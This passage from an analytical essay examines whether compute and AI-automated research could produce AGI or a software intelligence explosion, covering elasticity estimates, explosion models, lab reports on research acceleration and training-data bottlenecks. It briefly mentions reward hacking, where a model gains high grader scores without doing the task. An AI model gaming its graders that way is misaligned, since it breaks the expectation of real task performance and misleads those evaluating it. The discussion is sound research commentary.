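where H is the number of staff, w their wage and r the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of 1 will double its compute per employee, while one with an elasticity of 2.58 will increase it sixfold. Compute did become much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose faster still. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

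They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the scale of its largest models. This number is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. Better algorithms don't raise it, because they make the experiments and the models more efficient in the same proportion. The largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to wages, even as each operation became cheaper. This version estimates the elasticity at −0.10. This elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

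The disagreement is therefore about whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If they do, the relevant estimate is the one close to zero. If researchers can keep learning what they need from runs of a fixed size, 2.58 is more relevant. Gundlach and colleagues warn that scale-dependent innovations may look unimpressive in small trials, which supports the lower estimate, at least for that kind of innovation.

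The data are too weak to settle how far computing power can replace human researchers. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the second estimate reflects only whether laboratories with the same training compute employed fewer people when wages rose relative to the price of compute. The headcounts also include sales and office staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

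Whitfill and Wu report similar results from several checks, but one of them matters more than they suggest. When they calculated the price of compute differently, their estimate of the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and labor complements rather than substitutes. Even so, with an elasticity this close to 1, a laboratory could speed up its research by a large factor before reaching a limit. In the equal-weights example, a thousandfold increase in labor would multiply research effort by about 16, and the ceiling would be about 325.

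### The threshold for an explosion

To find out when the loop sustains itself, Whitfill and Wu combine research effort with an equation for the quality of algorithms, A:

dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ is above 1 if proportional improvements become easier to find as algorithms get better, and below 1 if they become harder. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. Since better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, the labor inside F grows with A. An explosion then requires

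- φ > 1, if σ is below 1;
- φ + (1−γ)λ > 1, if σ is exactly 1;
- φ + λ > 1, if σ is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu find the first requirement implausible because, if φ were above 1, a fixed group of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion without AI.

Eth had returned to the subject earlier in 2025, with Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which assumes that AI has already taken over all AI research. Their argument depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires. They estimated from the history of several kinds of software that r is between 1 and 4, and concluded that an explosion was a real possibility.

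If r is only slightly above 1, progress would not look much like an explosion. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months after AI takes over the research. If r is 2, the next two doublings take about eight and a half months and six months. If r is 0.5, they take two years and four years. If r is 1.07, the second doubling takes eleven and a half months, and even after ten doublings, when software is a thousand times as efficient, the next one takes more than seven months.

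Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, doubts that running more agents will have such an effect, because adding agents in parallel brings diminishing returns, which corresponds to a low λ in the equation above. If λ were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in research effort would make algorithms improve only ten times as fast. But human researchers duplicate one another's work too, so historical estimates of r already include ordinary duplication. His argument is therefore a reason to lower those estimates only if AI agents waste more effort than people do. Copies of a single model might, because they tend to have the same ideas, although a laboratory can also coordinate them more closely than it can coordinate its staff.

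### Capability and efficiency

Most models of this kind assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that, under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The paper instead models research as a list of tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. It defines capability as the share of the tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much work on those tasks a unit of inference compute produces.

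Learning to do more research tasks can't make up for a lack of progress in AI's efficiency, or vice versa. Tadepalli assumes that research tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. If AI could do half of them, even unlimited AI labor would raise research output only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90 percent, the limit would be about 370-fold. Approaching either limit takes more AI labor, which has to come from greater efficiency if the number of chips is fixed. An AI that learns new tasks without becoming more efficient only spreads the same chips over more work.

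An explosion therefore requires two separate returns to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency by dividing the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance by the rate at which laboratories add researchers:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Both rates are logarithmic. They correspond to about a 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency and 2.4-fold yearly growth in staff.

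Tadepalli measures capability by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures these horizons on software and research tasks. The longest horizon among leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to software. Given how METR's tasks vary in length, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. If people still had to do 40 percent of the work, one doubling would cut this to 16 percent and another to about 6 percent. The resulting return for capability is 3.45.

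Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs within the ranges found in the literature. The returns for both capability and efficiency exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them. In another 37 percent only capability improved fast enough, and in 7 percent only efficiency did. He warns against treating 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. Knowing efficiency's growth rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

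Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out experiment compute. The effect of this omission can be roughly estimated with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli uses in a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). In the formula, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If experiment compute has been growing fivefold a year, like training compute, then part of the past gain in efficiency came from running more experiments, and the number of experiments would stop multiplying once hardware was fixed. With Tadepalli's figures for efficiency and staff, the return for efficiency falls from 1.07 to about 0.4. With a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, which is Ho's best guess for all stages of training, it is about 1.06. In this calculation, whether the loop sustains itself therefore depends on which estimate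 of algorithmic progress is used.

Known scale-dependent algorithms also stop becoming more valuable when hardware is fixed. One of the estimates that Tadepalli combines counts only gains that don't depend on scale, and puts them at 0.09 a year. Using that estimate alone would give a return of about 0.1. Davidson estimated in November 2026 that scale dependence weakens the case for an explosion only a little. The figure of 0.09 is too pessimistic for a large laboratory, which could still discover new scale-dependent methods and get their full benefit at the size of its existing training runs.

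### Reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

All these models extrapolate from years in which people did nearly all the research. Laboratories have since begun to measure what their AI systems contribute. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research "intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents worked fewer hours than its research staff until June. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

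OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't keep pace with hours of work, which are an input. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more compute. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' work.

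An episode at OpenAI suggests that compute was scarcer than ideas. In August the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up about 85 percent of the drop. If ideas had been scarcer than compute, many of those chips would have stayed idle.

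In November OpenAI published a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. In a model like Tadepalli's, where tasks are complements, the weakest of these abilities matters most. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were using $23,000 of AI a day, yet OpenAI still called people "central to AI development".

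*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the company's usual trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International). Progress may have changed in between, but his remark comes from an interview, while the October finding is based on measurements.

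### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from outsiders with access to an AI lab. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. The team's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

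Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

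Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) roughly estimates that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take ten times as much research labor. Part of that progress comes from growth in training compute, which AI has not accelerated, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. If labor and experiment compute matter equally and have an elasticity of 1, speeding up software by some factor takes the square of that factor in labor, or about four to nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which increases the labor needed. The tenfold estimate is close to the twelvefold speed-up that some Anthropic staff report informally.

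If this is right, it is also evidence about the elasticity. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of extra labor could more than double the research effort, so software could hardly have improved two to three times as fast on fixed experiment compute. But Anthropic's experiment compute was not fixed. Tadepalli argues that a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. He calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra chips are counted. In an example with invented figures, Greenblatt's formula implies that tripling the rate of software progress takes 7.4 times as much labor if experiment compute follows its earlier trend, but only 4.2 times as much if experiment compute doubles.

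The blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's recent acceleration may be a one-time benefit of training models to reason at length, which OpenAI received earlier, rather than a result of automated research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration, of about 90 percent, to April 2024, roughly when companies began this training. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that this acceleration occurred mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled.

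METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, but it gives AI most of the credit for the current pace. Outsiders can't examine its reasons, because Anthropic removed, before publication, most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public data support a real acceleration, but they don't show how much of it came from automated research rather than from extra experiment compute or a late start with reasoning models.

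### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is a second possible sign of acceleration. OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. This means that perplexity, the effective number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

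The slow early rate is as striking as the fast recent one. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the finished models improved enormously. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though the code sample was small.

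gw's rival explanation is that delayed human research and unused compute arrived together, which fits the dates. The break coincides with Spud, a model from about March 2026 that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as the product of two years of research. GPT-6.2 Astra followed within about half a year. Outside estimates are that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI would have had time to fix its pretraining problems and then scale up once or twice. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas the fast decline should continue if automated research is the cause.

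Broader measures of capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a suggestion from METR's researchers that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has also published his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The drop in OpenAI's loss is good evidence that its pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement.

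### Research without human researchers

Automation could eventually make human researchers unnecessary, but the research would still have to be done. An AI that proposes a training method, tests it and keeps what works is doing AI research in Eth's sense, because he defines it by what the work achieves, not by who does it. If the same chips only ran existing models for customers, they would bring AGI no closer, however many there were.

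A company that already has an AI system capable of doing research can turn inference compute into research labor, so its hardware can supply part of the research it needs. But that system is the product of decades of human research, which a builder starting with only chips would lack. Complete automation may also come too late to help build the first AGI. Deciding what to pursue is the work that OpenAI's researchers have delegated least, and a system that could take over that work along with everything else might already be close to AGI. The first AGI is therefore more likely to come from people using AI that automates only part of their research.

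Builders who are short of hardware gain the least from automating research, because they can run fewer automated researchers and give each one fewer chips for testing its ideas. A cut in the chip supply would once have slowed research mainly by limiting experiments, but in a laboratory that relies on AI agents it also reduces the number of researchers.

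## Training data and experience of the world as a third input

Many people regard data as a third requirement for AGI because a learning program can't get facts about contract law or crop diseases from faster chips or better algorithms. Eth left data off his list and mentioned a shortage of it only as a problem for teaching human values to an AI. He wrote that people can give only so much feedback in a given time, and that emulated people who thought 1,000 times faster could give more.

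### Two inputs or three

In *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), written for Georgetown University's technology policy center CSET, Ben Buchanan called data, algorithms and computing power the "AI triad". Computer scientists had long used the same division. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, names the same three inputs. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of training compute.

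Others count only two inputs. Tom Davidson treats better data as part of software progress in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), and Anson Ho uses "software" to mean both algorithms and data in his review for Epoch AI.

Eth's two inputs can be sufficient if gathering data counts as AI research, but not if data is a separate input. This difference is only one of classification, so a better test is whether hardware and research can produce the data on their own.

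In a world with today's internet, a builder with as many chips and capable researchers as she wants could use the chips to generate data and have the researchers look for learning methods that need less of it. If that is enough, the two inputs can supply the data she needs. But she may still have to ask a surgeon to wear a camera, or wait five years to see whether a business plan worked. In that case she needs a third input, because the surgeon's movements and the business's results are neither computation nor AI research.

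### How much of AI's progress came from data

Forecasters often credit better algorithms for any AI progress that more compute can't explain. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that most of this progress came from better data. Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 with Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. The two have practically the same design, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Llama 2 learned mostly from unselected web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests used to measure models.

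The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better text, because Qwen3 also had more compute and more text, about 36 trillion tokens to Llama 2's 2 trillion. Millidge says his argument rests on experience in the field, not on detailed evidence. To separate the effects of design and data, he proposes training a 2022 design and a 2025 design, each once on 2022 data and once on 2025 data, with the same compute each time, and seeing which change helps more.

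Ho finds the argument plausible. His best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two designs don't differ enough to explain that gain, but better data could explain much of it. Still, Ho isn't sure the argument holds up quantitatively, because some studies that tried to leave out models trained on synthetic data also found very fast progress.

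*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that better algorithms contributed about as much as more compute to progress on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Most of the new algorithms reduced the compute a model needed rather than the data. If that pattern held generally, research would substitute well for chips but poorly for data. Ho and his colleagues found the opposite for language models, attributing most of the gain to data efficiency, but small changes to their method could reverse the result.

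How much credit data deserves also depends on how a model's performance is measured. Synthetic algebra problems do little to help a model predict ordinary web pages, so measuring loss on web text will miss most of their benefit. Mathematics tests will detect it, but higher scores may reflect preparation for those tests rather than general ability.

### What laboratories pay people for

AI companies spend heavily on data, which suggests they think it matters a great deal. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, reports a rough estimate from investors and insiders that AI laboratories spent over $10 billion on data that year. About five companies accounted for the vast majority of that spending. Mercor, which recruits experts to train and test models, passed $2 billion in annualized revenue in June 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent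 evaluation*). Companies that build foundation models supplied 91 percent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year, and it pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*).

Much of the spending on training data now goes to reinforcement learning environments instead of labels. An environment is a place for a model to practice, such as a copy of a shopping website, and each task in it comes with a grader that scores the model's attempt. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026). A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each. One supplier estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute to train on each task, so a badly made task can waste compute worth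 more than the task itself. In China, a record of how somebody used an application sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete recording of a piece of office work sells for about 10,000 yuan, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026).

Compute still costs much more in total. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026, while Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. The balance may differ for the later stages of training alone, where ddkang estimates in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data costs more than the additional compute.

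These purchases show that chips and researchers don't yet supply all the data laboratories want, but they don't show that AGI requires that data. Millidge concludes instead that a model which needs experts to demonstrate every skill lacks the central ability to learn that a real AGI would have. If so, AGI requires a better learning method, and companies are buying data to make up for not having found one.

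### How much human text is left

Bengio and colleagues estimated that the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, a figure that training sets were already approaching. Qwen3's training set exceeds it at 36 trillion tokens, but includes artificial and lower-quality text. *Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, gives a higher estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. If training sets grew 2.5-fold a year from Qwen3's size in April 2025, they would reach that figure in the second half of 2027.

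More compute can partly make up for a limited supply of text, because a model can train on the same text repeatedly. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text up to four times helps almost as much as training on new text. Further repetitions help less and less, and eventually not at all.

Text is also a small part of what people record. Bengio and colleagues estimate that video could add 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ tokens, and sensors in machines and household devices another 10¹⁷ a year. But a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph, so researchers need better ways to extract what is useful. If text ran out, builders would still have plenty of data, but much less of the kind that current methods use well.

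### AlphaZero, which made its own data

The clearest case of hardware and research producing data is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that David Silver and colleagues described in 2017. It learned chess without using any human games. After four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs.

AlphaZero has a neural network that looks at a position and produces two things: a probability p(a) for each possible move a, and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move in training, the program explores 800 continuations, guided by the network. This search gives a new set of probabilities, π(a), which is usually better than the network's first impression because it comes from looking ahead. When the game ends, its result z is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

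(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

The first term is small when the forecast matches the result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities before the search match those the search produces. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better examples to train on. AlphaZero uses compute to create examples slightly above its own level, so it can improve beyond the level of any human teacher.

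AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, about 300 times as many as a person would play at ten games a day for forty years. This inefficiency hardly mattered, because 5,000 of Google's specialized chips produced the games in nine hours. A system that uses data inefficiently can still get enough of it if chips can generate more.

AlphaZero started with the rules, which specified the legal moves, the position that followed from each one, when a game was over, and who had won. The programmers also chose how to represent the board and declared very long games drawn. A successor, MuZero, learned to look ahead without using the rules, but it still practiced with a program that enforced them. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and are enough to simulate any game exactly and determine its result, but nobody has a similar set of rules for medicine or politics.

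### Where practice can be manufactured

Mathematics and programming come closest to chess, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line or run a program against its tests. A model can therefore generate many solutions and learn from those that work. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more. Its practice problems came largely from translating about a million human-written problems into formal language.

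A model can start learning chess from random play because some random games end in a win, but random typing almost never produces a working program. Barber and Denain's interviewees want a model to succeed on a new task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, because if every attempt fails, the model has nothing to compare. At a 2 percent success rate, 64 attempts have a 73 percent chance of including a success, compared with less than 1 percent at a rate of one in 10,000. Language models succeed often enough because they have already learned from human text, so their self-practice still depends on what people wrote.

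Automatic checks can also be wrong. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and found serious problems in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks it examined, according to Huxiu. Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, as a leading concern. A repository may also contain a future version of the code that already includes the repair.

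| Skill | What generates practice | What judges the result | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess or Go | Games against itself | The rules | The rules |
| Mathematics and code | The model's own attempts | A proof checker or tests | Starting text, many problems and tests |
| Office work | Copies of websites and software | Graders that experts design | Tasks, graders and examples |
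| Managing a firm for years | Mostly real firms | Profits, long afterwards | Nearly everything |

Bengio and colleagues say that artificial data is riskier where answers are hard to verify, as in strategic planning or inventing scientific hypotheses. A model that learns from its own unchecked output can learn its own errors, which may compound over successive generations. Researchers are trying to train separate models to judge such output, but in February 2026 this approach was still largely theoretical.

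Physical feedback is slower as well as harder to simulate. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts the four hours AlphaZero spent learning chess with the decades engineers have spent on self-driving cars. A chess program can lose a million games without hurting anyone, but a car has to gather experience at the speed of traffic and can't safely learn by crashing.

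### Davidson's case for a delay

Davidson separates data shortages into three types. In a shortage of quantity, a company needs more of what it already has, such as encyclopedia articles. In a shortage of quality, it needs better demonstrations of skills the data already shows. In a shortage of coverage, the data doesn't show a skill at all. For example, a company might have thousands of finished financial models but no record of how anybody built one.

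He asks whether any of these would prevent a software intelligence explosion. He worries least about the quantity of data, because better software achieves the same ability with less compute and data, and a laboratory can reuse one dataset in every experiment.

Quality is a bigger problem because of what Davidson calls the "human-quality ceiling". So far, companies have improved their data mainly by filtering out bad text, recording experts and turning existing software into exercises, all of which rely on what skilled people already know or have built. An AI that has passed the best humans can't improve much further this way. It has to construct better examples itself, perhaps by using scarce compute to think about each problem for a long time. Davidson expects this to be possible because setting and checking a hard problem is often easier than solving it, as in AlphaZero's training and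 formal mathematics.

Davidson's most original point is that an AI may be worse at using a major technique it has invented than at using the old method. Current models understand the transformer because people have written millions of explanations, answers and programs about it, and reading the original paper would not have been enough. When an AI invents a technique of similar importance, no such material exists. A single report on the invention would help a human colleague more than it would help a model that needs thousands of varied examples. Davidson calls the burden of producing those examples a "paradigm tax" and expects it to disappear once AI learns as efficiently as people do.

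He thinks these problems would slow progress but not prevent it from accelerating, because they would lengthen each stage by about the same proportion. Suppose successive doublings of software efficiency would take 12, 8.5 and 6 months with no data problem. If the shortage adds 50 percent to each, they take 18, 12.7 and 9 months, so each doubling is still faster than the last. He would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long.

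This depends on the handicap staying constant. If it instead grew by a factor of 1.5 at every doubling, the same three steps would take about 18, 19 and 20 months, so progress would slow down. That could happen if each new technique were less like anything in human writing than the last, and AI did not get better at learning from a few examples. Davidson gives reasons to expect AI to get better at this, but he also says it is unclear how much more data-efficient language model training has become so far.

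He is also most confident about the period after AI has matched human researchers. Before that, he thinks a lack of data could cause a significant delay, because companies have plenty of code but few records of good judgment about which experiments to run. If reinforcement learning continues to generalize poorly, they may have to build training exercises for most parts of a researcher's job. Eth's claim is about how to reach the first AGI, so this earlier period matters more to it than the explosion that might follow.

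### The case that practice has to come from the world

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects a longer wait. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practice. Better learning methods don't help if there is no relevant data. For instance, he doubts that any company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

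The internet contains a lot of writing about such work, but Reed considers it the wrong kind because most of it describes the job or gives advice rather than recording somebody doing it. Learning management from it would be like training AlphaZero on chess commentary without any games. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself, which would help explain why AI learned it early.

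Reed also argues that simulation can't replace experience of the world, because automated researchers couldn't tell whether a simulated election was realistic unless they already understood real ones. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An isolated laboratory could raise its test scores without improving the abilities they are meant to measure. As evidence, he notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information also doesn't exist yet, such as how customers will respond to a product nobody has offered them.

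This is a strong argument against expecting a sealed data center to produce an expert in everything, but a weaker one against AGI. A talented graduate on her first day at a company also has no experience of running it, and nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence. An AI that could learn a new job from as little experience as she needs would meet the definition, even if it still had to do the job to become good at it. Reed accepts that superintelligence is possible and expects it to arrive through use in the real economy.

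Reed and Davidson therefore differ most over whether researchers could find such a learner without broad experience of the world. Reed says researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell good learning methods from bad ones, a concern similar to the hard paths hypothesis. Davidson replies that learning methods transfer well to new tasks, even though trained networks transfer badly. AlphaZero's chess network can't play Go, but the same method learned both games. Transformers began as a method for text but also work for images, sound and robot control. Researchers could develop a method on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as accounting software and a video game.

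The record supports Davidson on methods that need plenty of data. Nobody has shown the same for a method that learns from as little data as a person does, because nobody has developed one. Developing one may take some real-world testing, but probably far less data than training today's models to do every job separately.

Once such a method existed, collecting experience could be quick. Davidson calculates that 1,000 people in one occupation who recorded their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience. Reed told Transformer that the first recordings would probably not work and that learning to use them would take further rounds. Many firms would also refuse to share their recordings.

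### What evolution supplied in advance

The usual argument that data-efficient learning is possible is that people do it. A child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while a large language model trains on about 100,000 times as many. A teenager learns to drive in roughly 20 hours.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects that this counts only words. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child's eyes have delivered

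16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

which is roughly as much data as the text that trains a large language model. The teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has also spent sixteen years watching things move. But people who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data and grow up to reason as well as anyone else. The sheer volume of vision therefore can't be what makes human learning efficient.

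Another explanation is that evolution did much of the learning beforehand. The size of the genome limits how much it could have passed on. Only part of the genome's 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes concerns the brain, while 10¹³ tokens of text take up about 4 × 10¹³ bytes, so evolution couldn't have given babies anything close to that much information. It could have given them drives, a few expectations about objects and faces, and an efficient way of learning. It can also pass on some complete skills, such as a foal's ability to walk within hours of birth.

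People also learn things that evolution never prepared them for. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and no ancestor benefited from a talent for quantum mechanics. Whatever evolution supplied must therefore be fairly general, as Davidson argues. Culture also helps. A person raised alone would not discover calculus, but students learn it in a year because teachers have spent centuries arranging the examples, and an AI can read the same textbooks.

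The human case shows that a program short enough to fit in the genome can learn efficiently, but not how much experience it takes to find such a program. Human learning evolved through hundreds of millions of years of trials in the real world, which supports Reed's view. But evolution never selected specifically for learning that transfers to new subjects, and engineers can.

### Bodies and the meaning of words

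Some philosophers and roboticists have argued that an intelligent machine would need a body. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus attacked attempts to write down human knowledge as facts and rules. He argued that people understand a chair partly by knowing how to sit, and that no list of facts captures this kind of skill. Neural networks avoid part of his objection because they learn from examples instead of hand-written rules. Dreyfus later replied that a network without human needs and a human body would still not generalize from examples as people do.

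Rodney Brooks made the engineering case in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He noted that evolution took far longer to produce animals that could see and move than it then took to produce human reasoning, and suggested that reasoning is fairly easy once those abilities are in place. He built simple robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, on the principle that "the world is its own best model". AI has since developed in nearly the reverse order, with programs that write essays and prove theorems before robots can reliably clear a table.

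In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a related worry about meaning. He imagined somebody trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines words only in other Chinese words, so that each definition leads to more unknown symbols. He concluded that at least some words must get their meaning from a connection to things a system can perceive.

Current models have such connections because companies train them on images and sound as well as text. Text alone also contains more structure than the dictionary example suggests. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3, which had been trained only on text, a few dozen examples of color names paired with numerical color codes. GPT-3 then placed other colors roughly where they belonged. AGI as defined here depends on what a system can do, even if critics deny that GPT-3 knows what red looks like.

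Human development suggests that moving a body isn't necessary for intelligence either. Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy can hardly move but usually have normal intelligence. Their brains evolved in creatures that moved, though, so this is evidence about what an individual needs to develop intelligence, not about what evolution needed to produce the brain.

Bengio and colleagues report that robot models still struggled with unusual shapes and unexpected events in early 2026. Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that videos of people working can't teach robots to use their hands, because a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and video doesn't record touch. Neither more chips nor the existing internet can fill this gap in training data, but it is an obstacle to AGI only if manual skill is a kind of thinking.

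### World models and learning from experience

LeCun wants machines to learn how the world works mainly by watching it. The systems he proposes make abstract predictions of what will happen next, ignoring details such as the exact movement of each leaf, and use those predictions to plan. At Meta, his colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) on more than a million hours of video, then on only 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. It could then control arms in laboratories it had never seen, and moved unfamiliar objects to the right place 65 to 80 percent of the time. For this simple task, watching video replaced much of the physical practice. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to continue the work.

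David Silver and Richard Sutton put more weight on learning by acting. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argued that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn continuously over months or years, with rewards based on measured results such as a student's exam scores or a patient's heart rate. Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach.

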